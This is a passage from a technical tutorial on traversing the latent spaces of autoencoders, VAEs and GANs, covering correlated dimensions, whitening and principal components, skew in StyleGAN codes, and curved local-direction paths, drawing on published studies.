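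When the dimensions are independent, the two rows are identical. Chen, Janizek and colleagues therefore suggest re-expressing a model in terms of independent factors. Whitening removes correlation between the dimensions but can leave other kinds of dependence.

### A model in which fidelity survived

Ignoring correlation does not always ruin images, as Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapters as Data*. They studied LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes that each make an image generator draw one particular synthetic person. Their plain autoencoder turns an adapter into a code of 79,872 numbers and back, and a frozen diffusion model then draws the face.

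To generate new faces, they first drew each latent number independently, using that dimension's own mean and spread. The faces were well formed but nearly identical, because this method ignored the correlations between dimensions. They then sampled along the 256 leading principal components of the training codes, using the codes' spread along each component. The new faces were just as coherent and differed clearly in gender, age, hairstyle and colouring.

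Some arithmetic suggests why. The leading component holds 3.1% of the variance, about 2,500 times an even share among 79,872 directions. If all the dimensions have similar spreads, independent draws give every direction roughly an even share, so they move along the leading component only about a fiftieth as far as real codes do. The 5,734 training codes can span at most 5,733 directions, so nearly all of the random movement is in directions along which they never varied. Movement in those directions evidently changes the face very little. The decoder still returned usable adapters from the randomly drawn codes, even though they were off-distribution along thousands of directions.

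A second test started from real codes and added independent noise to every number. With noise at half the overall standard deviation of the codes, the faces kept their identity, and at three quarters they were still recognisable. At the full standard deviation, identity began to break down, mostly into a different or distorted face. When Grävinghoff and colleagues added equivalent noise directly to the adapters' weights, most faces had already collapsed into texture at three quarters. Ignoring correlations was therefore fairly harmless in the code space but destructive in the weight space. Mahalanobis distance alone cannot predict this damage, because it measures how unusual a code is, while the effect on the image also depends on the network that processes the code.

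Both tests move every dimension at once, and both rely mainly on visual inspection of the images. They do not show how a single large step in one dimension would affect an image.

### Empty pockets and the zero baseline

A code can also be unfamiliar when its Mahalanobis distance is small. Suppose all the codes are spread evenly around a ring with radius 2, centred on the origin. The two dimensions are uncorrelated and the mean is at the centre, so the centre has a distance of 0 even though no code lies there. A traversal that crosses the ring passes through this hole, which the spreads and correlations do not reveal. Finding a path around such a hole requires methods for curved latent spaces.

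In *dpVAEs*, Bhalodia, Lee and Elhabian (2019) call these holes latent pockets, regions where the assumed normal distribution has plenty of probability but the encoder places almost no images. They also describe latent leaks, regions where the encoder does place images but the normal distribution is unlikely to produce a code. They trained several kinds of VAE with extra penalties for better representations on points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. They then drew codes from the standard normal distribution and picked out those that the encoder was least likely to produce. For β-VAE and two related models, these codes lay in pockets and decoded to points off the crescents, even though their values were ordinary for the normal distribution.

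Their remedy adds an invertible network between the code and a second space, where the distribution is close to normal and has no pockets. With this network, the codes that had been hardest to cover in the β-VAE test decoded to points on the crescents. The paper also reports better samples for images of digits, house numbers and celebrity faces, which are much more complex than points in a plane.

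A more common way to leave the distribution is to isolate one dimension by setting all the others to zero. Whether this works depends on what zero represents in the model. Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, trains a plain autoencoder with 32 latent dimensions on 900 small galaxy images. The encoder ends with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no latent value is negative. The all-zero code is therefore at a corner of the latent distribution, far from the middle in every dimension that the model uses much.

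Ting sets one of a code's 32 numbers to 1 and the other 31 to zero. The decoded images show a compact source on a mottled background. Raising the 1 to 10 adds more structure, especially in the background. A value of 10 may itself be too large, since the two largest numbers for the real galaxy that Ting examines next are 2.9 and 2.0. But 1 is well within an ordinary range, so the mottling in the first images probably comes from the zeros.

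The next experiment starts from the code of that real galaxy and multiplies one of its two largest numbers by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. The galaxy's length, width and brightness change, and so does the background level, but the galaxy stays recognisable throughout and changes more smoothly. Ting explains that the other 31 numbers still describe it. Setting those numbers to zero changes the code much more than the step under study does.

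A zero baseline is reasonable in some other models. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as the image. Training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so zero is the mean of every dimension and the correlations are close to zero. To illustrate a feature of their face model, Galperin and Köthe generate one image with that feature's number set to −4 and another with it set to 4, leaving all the other numbers at zero, and subtract one image from the other. The results include clean changes in head pose and eye gaze.

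Even there, the row may look different if the remaining numbers are set differently. Galperin and Köthe aim for features whose meaning depends little on the others, and they add a training penalty that makes the effects of different numbers perpendicular in image space. An ordinary decoder is trained without this penalty. For a plain autoencoder, the safest baseline is an encoded image. The mean code is the next choice, if a check shows that it doesn't fall in a pocket.

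### What the training data allows

Correlation, like scale, could explain why slight changes to one dimension degraded the images in the multi-task study. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* varied each latent dimension from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When the encoder had learned ten tasks instead of one, the images stayed sharp, and some dimensions controlled an object's position or size. One guess is that an encoder trained to predict only one quantity produces codes that lie almost along a line, with strong correlations and tiny conditional spreads. Changing any one dimension alone would then move a code outside the distribution. Another possible explanation is that the codes lack information the decoder needs, which would fit the even worse images from an untrained encoder. Computing the ordinary and conditional spreads of the codes would help to decide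 between these explanations.

In a GAN with independent inputs, correlation between latent dimensions cannot be the problem, but there are still limits to how far you can move through the latent space. In *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) searched BigGAN's input space for directions that imitate simple edits such as zooming, shifting or recolouring. Short steps worked, but longer ones either stopped having any effect or made the image unrealistic. FID rose sharply for vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels and also rose beyond an eightfold zoom. The edits themselves may explain part of the rise, because FID compares the images with photographs in which objects are mostly centred.

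Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs set these limits. A direction that recoloured a jellyfish left a goldfinch yellow, and one that turned red sports cars blue didn't do the same to fire engines, which are nearly always red in the photographs. For 100 classes of object, they compared how much a property varied in the training data with how far they could move it. The correlations ranged from 0.28 for horizontal shifts to 0.59 for brightness with straight paths, and from 0.49 to 0.60 with curved ones. All were clearly above chance, but even a correlation of 0.60 leaves almost two thirds of the variation between classes unexplained.

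A further experiment supports a causal link. When a small GAN that draws digits was also trained on shifted, zoomed or rotated copies of its training images, the digits kept their shape over longer steps. The same approach failed on a more varied set of small photographs. The limits are not absolute, since StyleGAN could produce green faces, which its training data did not contain.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar request, a new value and a new combination of familiar values. Its diffusion models were trained from scratch on simple shapes and given the desired size, position, angle or number of objects directly. Models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels succeeded up to a radius of 24 and failed from 27. For positions outside the training square, accuracy fell from 49% at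 a distance of 4.6 pixels to 11% at 5.8 pixels, and some images contained several circles instead of one. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not help. Results also varied with the random seed. Of ten otherwise identical models, four handled all the unseen angles and three failed badly on those farthest from the training range.

The code (2, 0) is a new combination. Both numbers are familiar separately, and some decoders can handle that. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that add up separate images, one for each block of latent numbers. With one number in each block,

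$$f(z_1,z_2)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$$

In training, such a decoder receives $z_1=2$ with values of $z_2$ near 1.9, and $z_2=0$ with values of $z_1$ near 0. The training images within the cloud show how the image changes when either number moves a little. That determines $f_1$ and $f_2$ up to a constant image added to one and subtracted from the other, which cancels in the sum. So the decoder gets $f(2,0)$ right even though that pair never appeared in training. This works only if the cloud has some width, because if $z_2$ were an exact function of $z_1$, the training images would never show one changing without the other.

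Lachapelle and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the model must also learn the latent numbers, and the true numbers may be correlated. In one of their examples, a scene with two balls, a model trained without images of both balls high up can still draw them there. In their simulations, an additive decoder extrapolated in this way, but an ordinary one did not. Real images are rarely sums, since one object can hide another and a change of lighting affects everything, but a decoder may be close to additive for some pairs of factors.

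Ordinary networks can sometimes recombine factors too. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained models on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile in photographs of celebrities. A diffusion model drew a convincing face when asked for a blond man who isn't smiling, a combination missing from training. MaskGIT, which builds an image from a fixed vocabulary of discrete pieces, produced a severely distorted one. The researchers changed one part of the design at a time and traced most of the difference to whether the model learned to predict continuous values or discrete pieces. Recombination also became unreliable when they randomly withheld a tenth of the factor labels during training.

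These models received labels for the factors. A decoder with an unsupervised code may do less well, because no labels determine what its dimensions mean. The training data matters in both cases. Sethi and colleagues found that models did better when trained on many combinations with few images of each than on few combinations with many images of each. When factors are strongly correlated, a decoder has few combinations to learn from, and adding photographs with the same correlations would do little to help it render changes to one dimension alone.

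## Changing coordinates: principal components and whitening

A traversal can move the code along new directions, chosen so that the codes' coordinates along them are uncorrelated, instead of along the latent dimensions. The usual choice is the principal components. The first is the direction in which the codes vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. There are as many components as latent dimensions.

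### From codes to components

1. Collect several thousand codes of the kind the decoder normally receives. For a VAE these are the noisy draws, and for StyleGAN they are W codes.
2. Compute their mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which means writing it as $\Sigma=U\Lambda U^\top$. The columns $u_1,u_2,\dots$ of $U$ are the components, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance $\lambda_k$ along each of them.
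4. Express the starting code in the new coordinates, and change one of them in steps of its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$.
5. Map each result back to the original dimensions and decode it.

The change of coordinates in step 4 is the whitening formula:

$$v=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(z-m)$$

Multiplying by $U^\top$ gives how far the code lies from the mean along each component, and multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ divides each distance by the component's standard deviation. The numbers in $v$ are uncorrelated and have standard deviation 1. To map back, we compute $z=m+U\Lambda^{1/2}v$, so adding $t$ to $v_k$ adds $t\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,u_k$ to the code.

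In the earlier example of two dimensions with spread 1 and correlation 0.95, the principal components are the two diagonals. Their variances are 1.95 and 0.05, so their standard deviations are about 1.40 and 0.22. Moving two standard deviations from the mean along the first component leads to (1.97, 1.97), and doing the same along the second leads to (0.32, −0.32). The second step is short because the codes hardly vary in that direction. The code (2, 0), which came from moving the first number alone, becomes $v=(1.0, 6.3)$, which is ordinary along the first component but extreme along the second. The length of $v$ always equals the code's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which is 6.4 here.

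As with single dimensions, setting $v_k$ to values in a chosen range, such as −2 to 2, is safer than adding a fixed amount to it.

With fewer codes than dimensions, some variances are zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Keeping only the leading components avoids this. Grävinghoff and colleagues did so to restore variety to their generated faces, though their 256 components accounted for only 40.9% of the variance.

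Principal components also depend on the units of the original dimensions. Suppose dimension A has a spread of 4, dimension B has a spread of 0.1, and their correlation is again 0.95. The first component now points almost exactly along A, and the second almost exactly along B. A two-standard-deviation step along the second component changes B by 0.06 and A by hardly anything. If we first divide each dimension by its spread, the components are the two diagonals again. It makes sense to do this for a plain autoencoder because the spreads of its latent dimensions are partly arbitrary. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, prefer this version for the same reason.

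### What the components of a GAN control

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal components to find controls in pretrained GANs. For StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2, they drew a million random inputs, ran them through the mapping network and computed the principal components of the resulting W codes. This took about two minutes on a desktop computer. The method needed no labels, but someone still had to look at the images and name what each component did.

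BigGAN needed a detour. Its inputs come from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, so all the eigenvalues are equal and no direction stands out. Härkönen and colleagues therefore computed the components of the activity in the network's first layer. They then looked for the input direction $u_k$ that best matched each component, by minimising

$$\sum_j\lVert u_k\,x_{jk}-z_j\rVert^2$$

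where $z_j$ is the $j$-th random input and $x_{jk}$ is the position of its first-layer activity along component $k$.

In all the models they examined, only the first 20 or so components changed the viewpoint or the large-scale layout. Later ones affected appearance, background and detail. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the first 100 of 512 components held 85% of the variance, and images rebuilt from those 100 kept nearly all of the face's overall features.

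In an experiment with cat images, fixing the first eight principal coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the cat's pose and the camera angle roughly constant while changing its appearance. Randomising only the first eight did the opposite. Randomising the coordinates along eight random directions instead changed almost nothing. The leading components had a larger effect partly because eight random directions out of 512 hold, on average, only 1.6% of the variance. The separation of pose from appearance is more interesting, because a difference in variance alone would not produce it.

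Many components still mixed several properties. In the face model, the first component controlled apparent gender fairly cleanly, but the second changed both apparent gender and the direction of the head. StyleGAN feeds the W code separately into each layer of its synthesis network, so Härkönen and colleagues could often reduce such mixing by applying a component to only some layers. When they applied the second component to only the first three layers, it turned the head with less change in apparent gender.

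Other attributes still changed together. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and making it more family-friendly put it in woods or city streets. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The paper suggests that these pairings come from the training photographs. The effect of an edit also depended on the face. Adding wrinkles aged adults but not children, and the make-up control did little to male faces. Uncorrelated codes therefore don't guarantee that each direction has one meaning, or the same effect from every starting code.

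The components also differed in how far a code could move along them before the images became unrealistic. For the first ten or so, the limit was about 2 standard deviations in either direction. A much later component, which made faces rounder, could work from −20 to 20. That range was easier to reach because the edit applied only to the first five layers and the starting codes had been pulled 30% of the way towards the mean, a common way of improving StyleGAN's images. Still, a code 20 standard deviations out would be extraordinarily rare, yet the face remained plausible. Two standard deviations are a sensible default for leading components but may show too little of the effect of later ones.

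These are judgements by eye, and GANSpace doesn't measure whether component traversals give better images than traversals of single W dimensions.

### Removing the skew before whitening

Whitening adjusts spreads and correlations but not the shape of the distribution along each dimension. This is a problem in StyleGAN2's W space, where every dimension has a long positive side and a compressed negative side. The asymmetry comes from the last operation in the mapping network, a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2.

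*Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (Wulff and Torralba, 2020) reverses this by multiplying the negative numbers by 5, after which a normal distribution with a full covariance matrix describes the codes well. *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (Zhu, Abdal and colleagues, 2020) takes the same step and then whitens the result. To generate an image from a whitened code, we undo the whitening, multiply the negative numbers by 0.2 and pass the result to the synthesis network.

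Zhu and colleagues checked the whitened space by generating images from codes drawn from a standard normal distribution in it. These images had an FID of 3.28, close to StyleGAN2's 2.81. A normal distribution fitted directly in W gave 76.63.

This comparison is probably better evidence for removing the skew than for whitening. Sampling from a normal distribution with a full covariance matrix gives the same codes whether or not we whiten first, because the matrix already contains the correlations. If the distribution fitted in W had such a matrix, skew accounts for the whole difference between 76.63 and 3.28, but if it treated each dimension separately, missing correlations contributed too. Zhu and colleagues don't specify which they used.

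Skew alone could do a lot of damage. Suppose a number follows a standard normal distribution before the leaky ReLU. Afterward, only about 0.1% of values fall below −0.6, because they must have been below −3 beforehand. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the skewed values would put about 8% of values below −0.6. With 512 dimensions, each code sampled from this normal distribution would have about 40 numbers below −0.6, while a real code typically has one or none.

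Even after the correction, formal tests rejected a normal distribution for the codes as a whole, and only 219 of the 512 principal components passed such a test individually. The low FID suggests that these departures from normality have little effect on the images.

For another decoder, it is worth plotting each dimension and finding out which function produced the codes. Some functions cannot be undone. For example, the galaxy autoencoder in the previous section replaces negative numbers with zero, so their original values are lost.

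Even without skew, extreme values on the leading components can spoil an image. Wulff and Torralba compared the codes of StyleGAN faces that had visible artefacts, such as flower-like patches on the head, with those of clean faces. The codes of faces with artefacts had much larger values on the leading components, although these values were still plausible draws from the normal distribution. This fits the limit of about two standard deviations that Härkönen and colleagues found for those components.

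### A better starting code costs some likeness

The whitened space can also help with finding a starting code. StyleGAN has no encoder, so starting from a real photograph requires searching for a code that reproduces it. The search often uses a separate W code for each of 18 layers, which allows a close match to the photograph but can also produce codes far from ordinary ones. A traversal from such a code can fail even if every step is small.

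To keep the search closer to ordinary codes, Zhu and colleagues added a penalty, $\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength (it is not an eigenvalue) and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, summed over the 18 codes. When they raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.005 and then 0.01, the average LPIPS between photograph and reconstruction worsened from 0.20 to 0.25 and then 0.27.

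They then asked people to compare images made with the middle setting and images from essentially the same method without the penalty. The penalised version was favoured in 39.2% of responses for reconstruction, but in 80.0% for changes of age, 79.2% for lighting and 69.2% for pose. Among the three penalty strengths, the weakest did best on reconstruction and worst on age, as expected, but it also came narrowly first on pose.

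Wulff and Torralba found a similar trade-off. Their penalty raised the reconstruction error for real faces from 0.15 to 0.20. But when 22 people compared images decoded halfway between the codes of two photographs, they judged the penalised version more realistic in 89.9% of comparisons for faces and 70.2% across faces, cars, horses and churches.

The starting code also affects how much a step changes the image. Zhu and colleagues set the GANSpace coordinate for head pose to values from −2 to 2 standard deviations. The head turned through about 50 degrees on average from codes found with the penalty, and about 37 degrees from codes found without it. So when a row of images looks poor, we should compute the length of $v$ for the starting code before concluding that the step size is at fault. In 512 dimensions, an ordinary code has a length of about 23.

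### Whitening without changing the images

Because whitening is reversible, we can build it into a trained autoencoder without changing its reconstructions. We multiply the codes by a matrix $A$ in the encoder's last layer and by $A^{-1}$ in the decoder's first layer. The argument about rescaling single dimensions therefore also applies to rotations and mixtures of dimensions.

*MoRAE* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) builds whitening into a model of human movement. The encoder turns each frame of a movement into 32 numbers, and the decoder turns them back into joint positions and rotations. Adding whitening to both networks changed the outputs for 512 test clips by at most about 0.00005, which is rounding error. Since the decoder still gives the same output for the same code, whitening changes a traversal only by changing which lines we follow and how far apart the steps are.

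Changing coordinates can affect other uses of the codes. The same study trained a second network to generate codes from text descriptions. Its FID, here computed on movement features, worsened from 0.0253 to 0.0411 with whitened codes. In the original coordinates, the network reproduced the high-variance directions most accurately, and those directions mainly carried whole-body coordination. Whitening removed that advantage. It may therefore be better to use the original coordinates for generation and whiten only for the explanation.

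### The decoder remains more sensitive in some directions

A shift of one standard deviation is as common along the tenth component as along the first, but it may change the output less. *EAF-TTS* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in a speech system whose fixed decoder turns frames of 64 numbers into sound. The variance along the strongest component was 1,355 times the variance along the weakest.

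They estimated the decoder's squared sensitivity $s_k$ along each component, using the change in a spectrogram of the sound. The largest value was 31 times the smallest. After whitening, one unit along component $k$ covers a distance of $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ in the old coordinates, so the squared sensitivity becomes

$$\lambda_k s_k$$

The largest of these was 21,741 times the smallest. Taking the square root of each ratio gives the relative rate of change. Before whitening, the sound changed about 5.5 times as fast along the most sensitive component as along the least sensitive. After whitening, it changed about 147 times as fast. These ratios depend on the two most extreme components. Between the 95th and 5th percentiles, the whitened components differed by a factor of about 11.

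Whitening would equalise the sensitivities only if the decoder were less sensitive in the directions where the codes vary more. In this speech system, the high-variance directions tended to be slightly more sensitive, with a rank correlation of 0.28. The same algebra applies to image decoders, and Wang and Ponce had already shown in GANs that inputs with equal spreads can have very unequal effects.

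It is fine for some traversals in a set to change the image more than others. As with single dimensions, the standard deviation should determine where each row ends, and the sensitivity should determine the spacing.

Unlike the movement generator, the speech generator improved with whitened codes. Its score on an automatic measure of naturalness rose from 2.82 to 3.23, averaged over three training runs, even though the decoder's sensitivities had become more unequal. Neither the speech comparison nor the movement comparison tested traversals.

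### Any rotation is just as white

Whitened codes stay white if we rotate them, because their covariance matrix is the identity $I$ and any rotation $R$ changes it to $RIR^\top=I$. So there are infinitely many sets of whitened axes, and the codes' spreads and correlations give no reason to prefer one. Kessy and colleagues compare five common choices. For three of them, the table shows where a step of 2 from the mean along each new axis leads in the example with correlation 0.95.

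| Whitening | Step of 2 along axis 1 | Step of 2 along axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | (1.97, 1.97) | (0.32, −0.32) |
| ZCA | (1.62, 1.17) | (1.17, 1.62) |
| Cholesky | (0.62, 0) | (1.90, 2) |

All six codes have a Mahalanobis distance of 2, so they are equally ordinary, but they would lead to different explanations of the decoder.

**Principal components** put as much variation as possible into the first few axes, which suits someone who has time to look at only ten rows out of 512. But each axis may combine all the original dimensions, so its row can't show what a single one, such as dimension 7, does by itself.

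**ZCA whitening** multiplies the centred codes by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which is equivalent to whitening along the principal components and then rotating back. Kessy and colleagues prove that, if we first divide each dimension by its spread, this method keeps each new dimension as correlated as possible, on average, with its original. In the example, that average correlation is 0.81. If the original dimensions had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it would be 0.97, and the old labels would still be nearly right. The more strongly the original dimensions are correlated, the less the whitened ones can resemble them.

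**Cholesky whitening** takes the dimensions in a chosen order, and the result depends on that order. A step along its first axis moves only the first dimension, by multiples of its conditional spread. A step along its last axis is the joint move from the previous section, in which the other dimensions follow the last one.

Rotation can also make an interpretable code hard to interpret. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) describes an ideal face code with one number each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first number is 0.75 times the angle plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length, and the other two are similar mixtures. A decoder that first undoes the rotation reconstructs faces just as well, but none of the three numbers has a clear meaning on its own.

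### When a VAE's own axes are worth keeping

The same paper explains why the axes of a VAE are often less arbitrary than those of a plain autoencoder. An ordinary VAE adds independent noise to each latent dimension. The KL term penalizes low noise, so the encoder can't keep the noise low everywhere and does best to reduce it in the dimensions that affect the image most. This works better when the dimensions differ greatly in their effects, and some rotations of the code make them differ more than others.

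A small linear decoder illustrates this. Its two latent numbers change a three-pixel image along (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), so noise with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ causes an average squared error of

$$50\sigma_1^2+3\sigma_2^2$$

where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of those two lists. If the penalty fixes the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ at 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50\times3}$, about 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 52.4. The best rotation makes the two changes in the image exactly perpendicular, which would lower the error to about 23.2.

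Rolínek and colleagues extend this to nonlinear decoders, for small movements around each code. Training pushes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian $J$ towards being perpendicular, so each latent dimension tends to line up with one eigenvector of $J^\top J$ and mixes fast and slow directions less. The principal components in the paper's title are those of the images, not the codes. A VAE's axes match these components when the decoder is linear, and otherwise resemble them only locally.

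The argument requires the encoder's noise to be independent across dimensions. It also requires each dimension to be either well used or ignored, which was true for more than 90% of training time in all the tests. Finally, the dimensions must differ in how strongly they affect the image, because otherwise several rotations are equally good.

A test of this prediction measured how far each decoder's columns were from perpendicular, with 0 meaning exactly perpendicular. On a dataset of simple white shapes, a β-VAE scored 0.76, an ordinary VAE 1.08 and a plain autoencoder 1.62. A β-VAE whose noise could be correlated scored 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder. This ordering supports the explanation. The effect was much weaker on handwritten digits, where the VAE scored 1.59, the plain autoencoder 1.83 and a random decoder 2.11.

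Some newer VAEs drop the first condition on purpose. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (Yavuz, 2025) passes the noise through a learned matrix, the same for every image, so the noise is correlated across dimensions. This gives us less reason to expect the latent dimensions to be good axes. The columns of the matrix may be better axes, because the noise is independent along them.

For an ordinary VAE, it helps to look at the eigenvalues of the codes' covariance matrix before changing coordinates. If the KL penalty has kept the codes close to a standard normal distribution, the eigenvalues are all close to 1, and sampling noise determines the directions of the principal components. Rotating to them could replace fairly meaningful axes with arbitrary ones. To check, we can compute the components separately from two halves of the codes. If the two sets point in different directions, it is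 better to keep the VAE's original dimensions.

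## Following the data: local directions and curved paths

Principal components give one set of directions for the whole latent distribution. If that distribution is curved, no single direction follows the data from every starting code. Suppose the codes in the radius-2 ring from the section on correlation scatter around the circle with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the code (2, 0), the ring runs vertically, so raising the second number keeps the code near the data at first. At (0, 2), the same change moves the code directly away from the ring.

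A straight line leaves the ring even if it starts in the right direction. From (2, 0), a step of 0.5 upwards ends 2.06 from the centre, within one standard deviation of the circle. A step of 2 ends at (2, 2), which is 2.83 from the centre and more than eight standard deviations outside the circle. For short steps, the distance from the circle is about $s^2/2R$, where $s$ is the step length and $R$ the curve's radius, so halving the step cuts that distance to about a quarter.

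This suggests taking short steps and correcting the direction after each one. Ten steps of 0.2, each at right angles to the line from the centre, cover the same distance of 2 but end only 2.10 from the centre. To do this with a real decoder, we need to know which way the data runs at each code.

### Local directions from StyleGAN's mapping network

In StyleGAN2, the mapping network $w=f(z)$ can supply this information, because its Jacobian $J$ describes where nearby inputs land in W. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, split this matrix by singular value decomposition, which pairs perpendicular directions $a_i$ in Z with perpendicular directions $b_i$ in W:

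$$J a_i=\sigma_i b_i$$

A tiny movement along $a_i$ moves the W code $\sigma_i$ times as far along $b_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value. Choi and colleagues call the directions $b_1, b_2,\dots$, in order of decreasing $\sigma_i$, the Local Basis at $w$. The Jacobian used here describes how the codes spread out, while the decoder's Jacobian describes how fast the image changes.

The Local Basis is a local version of principal components. If we add a little normal noise, $c\varepsilon$, to $z$, the resulting W codes have a covariance matrix of about $c^2JJ^\top$. Its eigenvectors are the $b_i$, and the standard deviation along each is $c\sigma_i$.

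A traversal can simply add multiples of $b_k$ to $w$, which gives a straight line in a locally chosen direction. To make a curved traversal of total length $I$ in $N$ pieces, Choi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute $J$ and its singular value decomposition at the starting input, and choose a direction $k$.
2. Move the input code by $I/(N\sigma_k)$ along $a_k$. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ makes the W code move by about $I/N$, whichever direction we chose.
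3. Run the new input through the mapping network to get the next W code.
4. Recompute the decomposition there. Among the new W directions, take the one closest to the previous direction, and reverse its sign if it points backwards.
5. Repeat until all $N$ pieces are done, and decode the W codes.

Ten corrected steps around the ring still drifted slightly outwards. Step 3 prevents such drift because every W code on the path is an output of the mapping network. One decomposition took about 0.05 seconds on an inexpensive graphics card.

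The division in step 2 works poorly for the weaker directions because most of the singular values are close to zero. With $\sigma_k=0.01$, moving the W code by 1 would require moving the input by about 100, but a typical input has a length of only about 23. The method is therefore better suited to the first few directions than to all 512.

### The test on faces

Choi and colleagues compared Local Basis with two methods that use the same directions for every face, GANSpace and Shen and Zhou's SeFa (2021). SeFa needs no sampled latent codes. It takes the singular vectors of the first weight matrix after the latent code, which are the directions that this layer amplifies most and least.

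They moved codes along the first and second directions of each method, over path lengths of up to 12 in W, and computed FID from 10,000 images at each length. GANSpace and SeFa had fairly low FIDs on short paths, but these rose sharply with path length. Local Basis had much lower FIDs on long paths, both straight and curved. In sample rows for the first ten directions, images on the curved paths rarely collapsed even at length 12.

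Straight Local Basis paths also did well, so some of the benefit comes from choosing the direction locally rather than from bending the path. The test does not show how much of the damage to the other images came from curvature, because it matched the methods by distance in W and not by standard deviations or visible change. A length of 12 may exceed the limit of about two standard deviations for GANSpace's leading components, and the local directions may have altered the faces less.

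Another experiment measured the curvature more directly, using the angles between the subspaces spanned by the leading local directions at different codes. The subspaces were close for inputs 0.1 apart and much farther apart for random pairs of inputs, though still closer than random subspaces. The leading local directions therefore change across W but keep some common orientation. GANSpace's subspace was nearer to the local ones than the local subspaces of two random inputs were to each other, which may be why global directions often work over short distances.

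Moving along two directions at once made the difference easier to see. Choi and colleagues decoded a grid of codes around a starting face, with the first direction running across and the second running up. The GANSpace images were fairly stable along the two axes but deteriorated in the corners, while the Local Basis images stayed stable across the whole grid.

### Limiting the step in every direction

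Local Basis follows one direction at a time, while an edit may need several. *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* therefore accepts any proposed movement in W, writes it as a sum $\sum_i c_i b_i$, and limits each coefficient:

$$-\alpha\sigma_i\le c_i\le\alpha\sigma_i$$

The matching movement in Z is $c_i/\sigma_i$ along $a_i$, so the limit allows at most $\alpha$ in each direction. Inputs in Z have a standard deviation of 1, so $\alpha=1$ means at most one standard deviation per direction. As before, this measures steps relative to the spread, but now it uses the spread around the current code. The whole step can still be large, because moving one standard deviation in each of 512 directions covers a distance of nearly 23. Dividing by a small $\sigma_i$ is unstable, so the method ignores directions with a singular value of 0.05 or less.

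The 2023 study paired 1,000 random starting codes with random target directions and took 500 steps for each pair. It used six models of four types, trained on landscapes, butterflies, faces, paintings and cats. Straight lines and random movements ended in unrealistic images. The limited steps and the curved Local Basis path both kept the images realistic, but the limited steps made more progress towards the target, especially early on. They could combine many local directions, whereas the Local Basis path could use only the most similar one.

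With $\alpha=2$, FID worsened after about 50 steps and then gradually improved, as collapsed images became realistic again. The study suggests that the method can lead a code back to the region that the mapping network covers densely. This is useful when searching for good images, but in a traversal, a realistic final image doesn't show that the path still follows the intended factor.

Both methods need the input code as well as the W code. A search that reproduces a photograph using a separate W code for each layer doesn't provide an input code, so these methods may not apply to the photographs people most want to edit.

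### Using sample codes or a density estimate

Other decoders may have no mapping network. Choi and colleagues also applied Local Basis to BigGAN, using an intermediate layer instead of W. For an autoencoder, a more direct approach is to encode many images and find the principal components of the codes near the starting code.

The main difficulty is choosing the size of the neighbourhood. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws balls of increasing radius around sample codes and measures how the spread grows in each direction. Along directions in which the data really extends, the spread grows in proportion to the radius. Spread caused by curvature grows with the square of the radius, and spread caused by noise stays about the same. A good radius is large enough for the real directions to stand out from the noise but too small for curvature to matter much. For a StyleGAN2 model of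 wild animals, this analysis gave five real dimensions. *LatentGandr* then covers the sample codes with overlapping balls and computes separate principal components in each.

Six local components represented the animal codes more accurately than eight global ones, but this accuracy is a distance in latent space and does not measure the realism of decoded images. In a user study, 15 students each tried to recreate the same six target images with LatentGandr and with sliders for eight global components. Li and colleagues found similar accuracy with both, but LatentGandr took more interactions and time. Participants found LatentGandr easier to get started with and the sliders easier for fine adjustments. They also complained that single controls changed several features at once, so users of local components still have to work out what each direction means.

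Local components can also show how well an ordinary traversal of dimension $j$ follows the data near a given code. If the columns of $B$ are the leading local components, then $BB^\top e_j$ is the part of a unit step along dimension $j$ that follows the data. If its length is near 1, we can move the dimension almost alone at this code, while a length near 0 means that nearby codes hardly vary in that dimension. The calculation is quick, and its result can vary with the starting code.

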